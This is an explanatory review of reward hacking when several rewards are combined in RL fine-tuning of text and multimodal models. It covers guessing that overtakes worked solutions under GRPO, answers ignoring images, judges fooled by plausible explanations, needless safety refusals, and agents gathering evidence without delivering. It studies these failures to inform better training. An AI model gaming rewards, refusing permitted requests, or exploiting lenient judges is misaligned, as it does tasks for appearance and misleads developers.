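| both rewards | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| auxiliary reward only | 0.90 | 0 |
| primary reward only | 0 | 0.81 |
| neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| average sum of the rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
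| average true reward | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The true reward in the last row assumes that the developers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The guess gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and the worked solution gets 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.83. The unweighted sum still ranks the guess higher, by 0.09. This lead equals (1−η)(1−ρ), the probability that the worked solution gets no correctness reward, so the sum favours guessing only because solving sometimes fails.

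Li and colleagues simulated GRPO with groups of eight, starting from a policy that chose a useless action 50% of the time, a guess 5% and a worked solution 45%. At first the worked solution became more common, because it beat the useless action and the policy sampled it nine times as often as the guess. As the useless action disappeared, the guess's small lead over the worked solution began to decide the outcome. After 10,235 updates the policy guessed 99% of the time. The true reward rose at first and then fell towards 0.19, so the early part of the training curve would not have revealed the problem.

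Their theorem generalises this result to symmetric aggregation rules, meaning those whose total stays the same when the two rewards are swapped. The rule must also never lower the total when a response earns an additional reward, and must give a higher total for one success than for none. Under such a rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1 from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

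Li and colleagues compare the two actions in matching cases. Both earn the full reward in the same fraction η of cases. In the rest, the guess always earns one reward, while the worked solution earns an equal reward only with probability ρ. If the rest of the group stays the same, raising a response's total reward never lowers its advantage, so the guess has the higher average advantage throughout training. They then show that this lead eventually eliminates the other actions.

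The theorem's result also holds for exact policy-gradient training, which has no group standardisation, and a method that maximises the sum perfectly would choose the guess too, because the guess has the higher average sum. The takeover is not always reward hacking. If the developers value the rewards at w_P and w_A, with w_P larger, the outcome is worse for them only when ρw_P exceeds w_A. If the model almost never solves a task, a brief wrong answer might be worth more to them than a long one.

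The theorem also describes the end of training, which may take many updates to reach. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one simulation needed a million updates to reach 99%. The analysis replaces random sampling with the average update and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, so it cannot show whether a KL penalty would stop the takeover.

The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because standardising each reward separately can give two responses with the same sum different advantages. In the simulation with η = 0.1, MO-GRPO reached the guess after 7,186 updates, sooner than GRPO did. With ρ still at 0.9 and groups of eight, the outcome depends on the starting policy once η exceeds about 0.18. At η = 0.2, MO-GRPO kept the worked solution when the policy initially guessed 5% of the time, as in the original start, but switched to guessing when it initially guessed 20% of the time. Putting rewards on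 the same scale can therefore help when the objectives are compatible enough, but it does not remove the advantage of an easy reward.

### Where a small weight disappears

The obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary reward less weight. Without division by the standard deviation, when the two objectives are incompatible (η = 0), training selects the worked solution if the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below ρ. Simulations by Li and colleagues show that GRPO behaves differently. The table gives the largest ratio at which training still selects the worked solution.

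| Success rate ρ | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts with 85% solutions | GRPO, policy starts with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO is less likely to reward guessing on questions the model usually solves. A single guess among seven correct solutions has the lowest total and gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the difference in weight. On hard questions the effect is reversed. If no response in the group is correct, a lone guess gets +2.65 whatever the auxiliary weight. The zero in the last column means that guessing won even when the auxiliary reward had a thousandth of the primary reward's weight. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives an approximate version of this cancellation for auxiliary rewards that can take many values.

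Groups without a correct answer can be very common. Before Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, only 4.9% of its attempts at the held-out questions were correct. On training questions of similar difficulty, at least two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct answer (0.951⁸ = 0.67), and more if the successes were concentrated on a few questions. A single weight has to apply to both these questions and easier ones, and the model's success rate on each question changes as it learns.

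### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on text-only models. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on difficult mathematics problems, with at most 512 tokens per response, and evaluated them on 1,498 other problems. One auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens, which can also be correct. The other, which imitates a flaw in an automatic grader, was for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

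The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Negative answers: share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
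| weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| auxiliary reward only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

When trained on an equal sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, the model stopped reasoning and put a guess straight into the answer box. Training still succeeded by the measure it optimised, since the held-out rates of correct and short responses add up to an average proxy reward of 1.207 for this model, compared with 0.702 for the one trained on correctness alone. Its pass@4 is barely above its single-attempt accuracy of 20.7%, which suggests that it gave much the same guess each time.

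Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on which model is used for comparison. The guessing model is far worse than the one trained only on correctness but better than the original model, so it does not meet the stricter standard of *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a model to do worse than the starting policy. The original model's score is probably low partly because of the 512-token limit, since its responses averaged 497 tokens. The runs with negative answers are clearer cases of reward hacking because accuracy fell below its starting level.

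The programming experiments, where the auxiliary reward favoured fast execution, show this too. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 on 185 held-out problems was 0.459 before training and 0.593 after training on correctness alone. Training on the equal sum of the two rewards lowered it to 0.350, and MO-GRPO lowered it to 0.372, because the models wrote fast programs that gave wrong results. When the time limit was too short for any correct program to meet, pass@4 after training on the equal sum was only 0.108.

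The notable exception to the collapses in mathematics was the 0.9/0.1 weighting on Qwen3-4B with an auxiliary reward for negative answers, which kept pass@4 at 0.616. The same weighting failed on that model with the brevity reward, and on Qwen3-1.7B with the reward for negative answers, where it left pass@4 at 0.040. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and it always ended up producing almost only negative answers; smaller weights only delayed this. The larger model may have been safer because it solved more problems, which would leave fewer groups without a correct answer, but the experiment does not isolate that explanation.

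The weight was still working after 500 steps, but it might have failed with more training. Under the equal sum, the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of its run with negative answers. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

Almost all of these runs used no KL penalty. In separate tests, Li and colleagues added one to the equal sum, with a coefficient of either 0.01 or 1. At 0.01, Qwen3-4B still collapsed, to 20.3% accuracy per attempt with the brevity reward and 2.0% with negative answers. At 1, accuracy was 5.4% and 5.1%, hardly above the original model's, so the penalty had prevented learning as well as hacking. These tests don't show whether an intermediate coefficient would have worked.

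### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

The last row of the table shows the remedy of Li and colleagues, Trust-Anchored Gating. With one auxiliary reward, the total is

R = r_P(1 + λr_A)/(1 + λ),

where r_P is the primary reward, r_A the auxiliary reward and λ the strength of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. If nobody in the group solves the question, all totals are 0 and there is no advantage for brevity to claim. Li and colleagues prove that, in their two-reward model, this rule leads GRPO to the worked solution from any start, as long as ρ is above 0 and η below 1.

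Correct answers must still receive some reward when they are long. Li and colleagues also tried giving a reward only when a response met both objectives, so brevity alone earned nothing. Qwen3-4B still ended with a pass@4 of 0.219 under the brevity condition, because a short guess that happens to be right receives the full reward while a correct long solution receives none.

The gate shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 44% compared with correctness-only training, but pass@4 fell by about five points. The smaller model still gave many short wrong answers. Of all its responses, 16.4% were short and correct, while 38.6% were short and wrong. The rule gives every wrong answer zero reward, whatever its length, so it does not penalise short wrong answers more than long ones. The method is not very sensitive to λ. Across values from 0.25 to 4, the smaller model's accuracy per attempt stayed between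 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for the equal sum.

Liu and colleagues had already used essentially the same gate, giving their length reward only for correct answers. With equal weights, their totals are 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct long one and 2 for a correct short one. These are twice the totals of Trust-Anchored Gating with λ = 1, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. The Trust-Anchored Gating paper adds the convergence proof, stronger tests against conflicting rewards, and a way to choose the primary reward.

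In the milder setting of Liu and colleagues, gating did not consistently help under GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but its accuracy on the easier MATH benchmark fell from 94.1% to 93.2%. With GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of AIME responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The accuracy gain suggests that gating and separate standardisation can complement each other. Ungated training probably did much less damage here because most problems can be solved within 4,000 tokens, whereas a limit of 200 tokens is often too short.

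### How the gate picks its primary reward

A developer who knows that correctness matters most can make it the primary reward. Li and colleagues also propose a test for when the priority is unclear. They train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps, generate responses to 256 held-out prompts with each copy, and measure each copy's per-token KL divergence from the original. The reward whose copy diverged least becomes the primary one, and training on the combined reward starts again from the original model.

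The idea is that an exploitable reward makes the model adopt behaviour that was very rare before, such as answering every problem with the same negative number. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Estimating it in the other direction, from the original model's responses, gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have selected brevity. The original model hardly ever produces the new behaviour, so its responses are a poor measure of how far the trained copy has moved.

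The test chose correctness in every experiment, but low drift is not evidence that a reward matters. A model that already formats most answers properly would need to change very little to maximise a format reward. The test could then choose format as the primary reward, and the gate would reward well-formatted wrong answers while withholding rewards from correct answers in broken format. Li and colleagues note that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

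Their auxiliary rewards were also synthetic, and the method assumes that one objective deserves priority over all others. That suits a mathematics problem with a known answer. But a multimodal model may have to both answer correctly and mark the relevant part of the image, and if the developers need both, neither is a bonus for achieving the other. The gate also depends on a reliable primary reward. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* uses the majority answer in place of a known correct one, and notes that all the responses may agree on a wrong answer. When they do, the auxiliary term can still produce full-sized advantages among those wrong responses.

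## Rewards that do not check the image

Rewarding correct answers works well in text-only mathematics, where a model that answers correctly has usually solved the problem. When a question includes an image, a model can often answer correctly from the wording of the question or general knowledge, without using the image. Most rewards for multimodal models depend on features that are easy to check, such as the format, some keywords or the final answer, so the model can earn them without reading the image.

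### What a model learns from blank images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with a reward for correctness and format. They trained another copy on the same problems but replaced every picture with a grey canvas, then tested both copies with the real pictures. Accuracy was 17.5% before training. It rose by 23.8 points after training with real pictures and by 12.5 points with grey ones, so about half the gain did not depend on having the real pictures during training. For the 7B model, the share was nearly four fifths. On questions where the original 3B model already gave a readable answer, the share was also about half, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain from training with grey pictures.

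The trained models still needed the images at test time. Without them, even the model trained on real images gained less than four points. A benchmark score can therefore depend on the image even when training has done little to improve how the model reads images.

Longer training on real pictures made the 3B model worse at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates. Its accuracy on geometry problems still rose, to 43.6% and 45.3% in two runs of 400 steps. Ye and colleagues tested the plot-reading skill with pairs of plots that differed in the point's position, and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both right. The share of pairs solved fell from 45.5% before training to about 41%. The 7B model, however, improved slightly on this test after ordinary training.

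### Three rewards for safety questions

Yao and colleagues studied rewards that are easy to compute more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Before this fine-tuning, each model had learned from example responses, and that version served as the baseline.

The outcome-only reward uses a program that searches the response for refusal phrases. On a risky question, a refusal earns 3 and any other response −3. On a harmless question, a refusal earns −1.5 and any other response 1.5, whatever it contains. The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 if the response is longer than five words.

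Yao and colleagues attribute needless refusals to the larger differences in reward on risky questions. Under GRPO this explanation is incomplete, because each response is compared only with others to the same question, and standardising rewards within that group removes differences in scale. On a clearly harmless question, refusing always scores worse than answering. The penalty per word may matter more. If all eight responses answer a harmless question, a six-word reply receives 1.54 and a 60-word description receives 1.00, even if only the description is useful. A single short reply among seven long ones would get an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. On ambiguous questions, the reward directly favours refusal, with 2.0 for refusing and 0.5 for answering.

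The answer-aware reward halves the score for refusing or answering, after some changes to its values, and adds

3√c,

where c is the share of the words in a reference answer that also occur in the response. If the six-word reply contains a tenth of the reference's words and the long description half of them, they earn 0.95 and 2.12 from this term. The difference of 1.17 more than makes up for the charge on length. This is still a crude check. A response that misreads a number on a sign may share nearly every word with the reference.

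The evidence-aware reward adds a check against the image. For the safety questions, another model listed an average of about 19 visible details per picture, including objects and people. A response scores higher for mentioning items on the list and lower for using content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

### How Yao and colleagues measured hacking

The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, received each new response along with the image, the question, its risk label and a reference answer. It classed a response as hacking if, for example, the response was a needless refusal or a generic reply that ignored the question. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses classed as hacking.

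The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of responses the judge classes as hacking, counted only on questions where the training reward scores the new response above the baseline's. Suppose the judge classes four of ten new responses as hacking, so the reward hacking rate is 40%. If the reward increased on five of the ten questions, and three of the four hacked responses are among those five, the newly rewarded failure rate is 3/5, or 60%, which means most of the reward increases went to bad responses.

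Yao and colleagues found this pattern in both the 2B and 32B models, with the outcome-only and the answer-aware rewards. They conclude that training created failures. The measure alone can't establish that, because it can count cases where the baseline's response was already bad. For example, if the baseline refused needlessly and training only shortened the refusal, the reward would rise and the case would count as newly rewarded.

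Direct comparisons with the baseline are better evidence. The judge also scored the old and new responses separately from 0 to 10. For the 2B model trained with the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points while the training reward rose, so training made the responses worse.

### What checking the answer changed

The table shows the reward hacking rate on safety questions with clear risk labels.

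| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Hacking was less common in larger models and with the answer-aware reward. At 2B, it fell from 42.6% to 25.5%, a difference of about 55 of the 320 test questions, which is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. Yao and colleagues also changed the scores for refusing, so the answer check may not account for the whole drop.

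Under the outcome-only reward, the judge scored 54.9% of even the 32B model's responses below the baseline's. The answer-aware reward reduced this to 26.4%, and the average score rose by 0.22 points. At 8B the average barely changed (+0.01) and 41.7% of responses were worse than before, so a low hacking rate doesn't mean that training helped much.

Hacking was more common when the data included ambiguous questions. For the 2B model, the rate rose to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, 30.6% with the answer-aware one and 36.7% with keyword evidence. Yao and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about charts, rewarding it only for format. The reward increased 4.7-fold, while accuracy increased 1.1-fold.

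In the stress test with the fixed refusal phrase, GRPO led to less hacking than RLOO at every size from 2B to 8B. DAPO was about as bad as RLOO at 2B but had the lowest rate of the three at 8B, so the ranking depends on model size. RLOO damaged harmless conversations most. At 8B, 86.1% of its responses to harmless questions were worse than the baseline's. These results come from an extreme reward, which also gave 1 point to any response containing "sorry" or "cannot" and so made the full refusal easier to discover. The algorithms may also have differed in how they used the KL penalty, since the RLOO runs included it in the reward, whereas GRPO normally applies it separately.

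The study uses one family of models, and no large-scale human evaluation confirms the judge's decisions. Because the same judge assessed every reward design, the differences between designs are more convincing than the exact rates.

### When the verifier is the weak point

Adding keyword evidence raised hacking at every model size. The increase at 2B, from 25.5% to 27.7%, is about seven responses and could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for an increase at all four sizes, though the models were tested on the same questions, so their results are not fully independent.

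The formula may explain this. Naming five of the 19 listed items adds 0.38 to the reward, even if the response says nothing else about them. The reward falls by 0.8 if half of the response's content words are in neither the list nor the reference, even if those words describe the picture correctly. The model can therefore score well by naming listed items and otherwise keeping to the reference's words.

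For chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a model judge that checked whether the image supported the response's claims. The hacking rate was 8.5%, down from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward. They conclude that the reliability of the verifier determines whether visual evidence helps. This is reasonable, but the task changed along with the verifier, so the experiment does not isolate the verifier's effect. A cleaner test would use both verifiers on the same questions. The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also served as the judge in chart training and measured hacking afterwards, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts.

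A plausible explanation can lead a model judge to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 multimodal models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with no reference answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average, but only 28.6% when the same answers came with a plausible step-by-step explanation. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the rate fell from 43.8% to 18.8%. A plain justification lowered the average rejection rate by nearly the same amount, and it also worked on chart questions. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers with explanations than without.

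The judges also became more willing to accept correct answers, and their ability to distinguish right from wrong did not clearly change. But a model in training could exploit their leniency by learning to write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Cai and colleagues did not train a model against these judges, so how much a model would do this is unknown. Their result applies more to the judge that Yao and colleagues used during chart training, which had no reference answer, than to the judge that measured hacking on the safety questions, which had one.

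Reward models trained on human preferences can ignore the image too. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that multimodal reward models were almost as accurate without the image on familiar kinds of data. They had learned text patterns that distinguished good from bad responses in that data but failed on new data. A reward computed from the image can also be exploited. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that were meant to mark an object with a box but raised their hit rate by shrinking the box to a single pixel or stretching it over the whole image.

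### Image generators and the flaws no reward detects

Image generators are a useful comparison because their rewards do check the image. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro with HPS, an aesthetic reward that predicts human preferences, and with rewards for consistency with the prompt. One of these consistency rewards, GDino, uses an object detector to check for the requested objects. Another, ORM, is a multimodal model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.

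The HPS reward led to garish, oversaturated colours, and the consistency rewards led to simple scenes centred on the objects. The table gives the 7B generator's scores on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as its judge. ArtifactReward, in the last row, is an additional reward that Hong and colleagues developed.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
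| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| GDino | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone is a clear case of reward hacking, because it improved aesthetics but made realism and consistency worse than before training. Combining HPS with GDino raised all three scores above their starting levels, so adding a second reward can effectively counteract hacking. The evidence of hacking is weaker for the 1B generator, where each of these rewards improved all three scores, although Hong and colleagues saw other quality measures fall during training.

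They call the combination only a partial solution because the pictures still contained distorted objects and duplicated limbs. To test whether the rewards could detect such flaws, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149.

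ArtifactReward uses another multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to refine the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it to training raised the realism score from 0.570 to 0.647. The aesthetics score fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the less exaggerated colours.

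### Combining rules with a learned reward

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) argues for combining several rewards when training models that answer questions about images. Its method, HARMO, chooses the accuracy reward according to the question. A rule checks answers to questions with a definite solution, which make up about three quarters of the training questions, and a learned reward model scores answers to the open-ended ones. HARMO adds a format reward and a penalty for wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the group. It does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, so it does not scale up small rewards.

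The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy, in per cent, as Gulhane and Indurthi added the components. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| rule or reward model | 40.4 | 25.5 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 31.0 | 42.5 |
| with format | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 43.1 |
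| with format and length | 44.5 | 24.1 | 68.0 | 47.1 | 31.6 | 43.1 |

Most of the gain came from the accuracy reward. The length penalty kept responses from getting shorter, but it lowered three of the five scores and left their overall mean unchanged. Gulhane and Indurthi emphasise the three mathematics benchmarks, where the mean improved.

Using the learned reward model for every question gave a mean of 41.3%, so replacing it with a rule where possible probably helped. The experiments do not include training with the rule alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the learned reward adds, or whether combining the two works better than using the better one alone. When Gulhane and Indurthi replaced the reward model with a simple text comparison between the response and a reference answer, the mean was 41.9%, compared with 43.1% for the version with the reward model and format reward. This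 suggests that the reward model helped somewhat, but not that it helped by checking the image.

HARMO also did not measure reward hacking, apart from tracking how short the responses became. A model can score higher on benchmarks while learning little about images, as the experiment with grey canvases showed. HARMO is decent evidence for using reliable rules where they exist, but weak evidence that a varied set of rewards prevents hacking.

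### What reweighting cannot supply

Changing the weights does not help when none of the rewards scores the clean image higher than the flawed one. Hong and colleagues collected one such pair for a prompt for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. HPS gives the clean image 0.3293 and the flawed one 0.3362, while GDino gives both 0.4 and ORM gives both 1.0. Any positive weights for these three rewards will therefore favour the flawed image.

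In general, if rᵢ(x) ≤ rᵢ(y) for every reward i, then

Σ wᵢrᵢ(x) ≤ Σ wᵢrᵢ(y) for all weights wᵢ ≥ 0.

If one response scores higher than another on every reward, an adaptive scheme cannot reverse their order as long as all responses to a question share the same positive weights, even if those weights change at every step and for every question. Standardising each reward separately doesn't help either, because it preserves the order within each reward. Reweighting can therefore help only where the rewards disagree. Two responses that give the same correct answer in the same format get the same weighted sum of answer and format rewards under any weights, even if only one of them relies on the image.

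Developers can instead change the questions so that a correct answer requires the image. Ye and colleagues created plots with many labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. With the same kind of answer and format reward as before, the 7B model's accuracy on new, denser plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey canvases gave almost no gain. When the prompt also contained a caption from which the model could read the answer, the gain after 30 steps fell from 32.3 to 12.0 points. Training only on these plots lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, but training on a mixture that was one-third plots preserved that accuracy and kept over 80% of the gain in plot reading.

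Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, used a similar remedy for models that take in both images and sound. When asked which instrument is playing, such a model may name the one in the picture. Ma and Lin found that the image affected answers to questions about sound roughly as much as the sound did. Adding rewards meant to encourage use of the right input did not remove the problem. They then trained the model on recordings paired with the wrong pictures, such as a trumpet sound with a picture of a cello, with the sound determining the correct answer. This reduced the image's share of the influence on the model's answers by 59.9%.

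The weights do matter when one of the rewards contains information about how the model uses the visual input. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos with the reward

R = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh.

Here a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the right format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. Xu takes this as a sign that the model is not following the video. Without the penalty, 91% of answers on a separate test set stayed the same after shuffling. The share fell to 67% with λ = 1 and 48% with λ = 2.

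Accuracy also fell, from 82% to 61% and 55%. Xu interprets this mainly as the loss of correct answers that the model had reached without watching the video. The penalty may also have done real harm, because some questions need only a single frame, and a correct answer to them should stay the same when the frames are shuffled. With λ = 1, such an answer earns 0, less than the 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

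The penalty's effect also depended on when it started. Xu applied it with λ = 1 for 50 steps, starting from different points in a run that had begun without it. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the shortcut had taken hold, but stayed between about 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. This result comes from one model and one kind of penalty, but it suggests that raising the weight only after hacking becomes visible may be too late.

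## Changing the weights of objectives during training

Xu's experiment suggests that a weight should change before the model comes to rely on a shortcut. In most methods for doing this, a program collects a batch of responses and uses it to measure the state of training, for instance from the average and spread of each reward. The program then computes new weights and updates the model with the weighted rewards before collecting the next batch. The methods differ mainly in what they measure. A developer can also skip the measurement and change the weights on a preset schedule.

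### A schedule fixed in advance

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a multimodal model, to edit film trailers. The model works over many turns, calling tools to look at shots and check audio, and finally delivers an edit. An outcome reward scores only what it delivers. A process reward, from a separate judge model, scores each turn. Zhao and colleagues standardised the two separately and added them:

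A = A(outcome) + λ·A(process)

In one run λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten, and remained there. The table gives results on films outside the training set. Fine Cut, the longest of the four tasks, involves adding sound and transitions.

| Training reward | Attempts cut off | Tool calls per attempt | Score, all tasks | Score, Fine Cut |
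|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 1.5% | 61 | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| outcome only | 0.3% | 52 | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| outcome and process, fixed weight | 44.1% | 166 | 0.334 | 0.239 |
| outcome and process, decaying weight | 6.2% | 100 | 0.447 | 0.293 |

With the fixed weight, the outcome reward declined after update 30 while the process reward kept rising. The judge had rewarded the model for inspecting footage and reasoning about it, which helped at first. Later the model kept gathering evidence until it ran out of budget, often without delivering anything. It scored 0.482 on selecting shots, compared with 0.657 before training, so this is reward hacking even by the strict standard of *Correlated Proxies*.

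Gradually reducing the weight during training repaired most of the damage and kept the early benefit. The gain over training on the outcome reward alone came mainly from Fine Cut, which had 26 test tasks. On two of the three shorter tasks, reducing the weight did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone.

A timetable was enough here because the process reward was only a means to a better edit. Its weight could fall to zero, and the outcome reward could guide the rest of training. A timetable like this would be less suitable for an objective that has to last, such as a readable format. Developers also need to know when to change the weight. Zhao and colleagues chose their window after seeing the fixed-weight run fail, and another model or task could need a different one.

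### AMRP: shortfall, volatility and progress

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, set the weights from the run itself. Their rule, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps a running average μ of each reward, in which the newest batch counts for 10%. It also tracks the reward's standard deviation σ and the latest change in its average, Δ. From these it computes three factors for each objective i, shown here with the default settings for mathematics:

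shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ))

volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/(μᵢ + 0.001)

progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ)

Here μ̄ is the mean of the running averages of all objectives. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large x. An objective therefore gets more weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot for its level, or has stopped improving. With K objectives, the weights are

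wᵢ = K·SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ,

which makes them average 1.

Suppose a model trains on two objectives, correctness and format, each scored 0 or 1 and weighted equally at the start. Over the first three batches, format improves quickly while correctness declines.

| Update | Correct in batch | Format kept in batch | Running average, correctness | Running average, format | New weight, correctness | New weight, format |
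|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0.295 | 0.525 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 20% | 100% | 0.286 | 0.573 | 1.66 | 0.34 |

After the first batch, the shortfall, volatility and progress factors are 0.97, 2.52 and 0.69 for correctness, with a product of 1.70, and 0.47, 2.00 and 0.69 for format, with a product of 0.66. This gives correctness a weight of 2 × 1.70/(1.70 + 0.66) = 1.44 from the second update. By the third batch, the product for correctness is 4.9 times that for format, mainly because the shortfall factor is 2.8 times as large, compared with 1.4 times for volatility and 1.2 times for progress.

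A right answer in broken format and a wrong answer in good format started with equal scores, but after three updates the right answer scores 1.66 and the wrong one 0.34, so training now clearly favours the right answer. However, the new weights make no difference in a group of wrong answers where only one keeps the format, because GRPO's standardisation cancels the size of the weight. AMRP can't remove this effect because it never sets a weight to zero.

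The running averages also respond slowly. In the third batch every response keeps the format, yet the running average is only 0.573. After a sudden change, the average moves 41% of the way to the new value in five updates (1 − 0.9⁵). In Yuan and colleagues' example of a fixed-weight run, accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0% between steps 35 and 40 while the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973. AMRP would respond late to a drop like that if it had to detect the drop first. It protects against one mainly by favouring the lagging objective from the start.

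### How well AMRP worked

Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP only on text-only models. In mathematics, they rewarded accuracy, format and length, and gave the full length reward to responses of up to 2,800 tokens. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct over three benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method with two versions.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
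| none (before training) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Fixed weights led to clear reward hacking: the model gave short, well-formatted wrong answers, and its accuracy fell far below its starting level. AMRP prevented this but led to more responses that were too long or badly formatted, which is a reasonable trade-off if correctness matters most.

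It is less clear how much of the gain depends on adapting the weights. With fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, accuracy reached only 45.9%. But under those weights, a wrong answer that is short and well formatted gets the same reward, 1.5, as a correct answer that is neither. Yuan and colleagues did not test fixed weights that made accuracy clearly outweigh the other rewards combined. Changing the algorithm alone also removed most of the accuracy loss shown in the table. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO. AMRP added another 4.7 points under GDPO and 3.5 under PPO.

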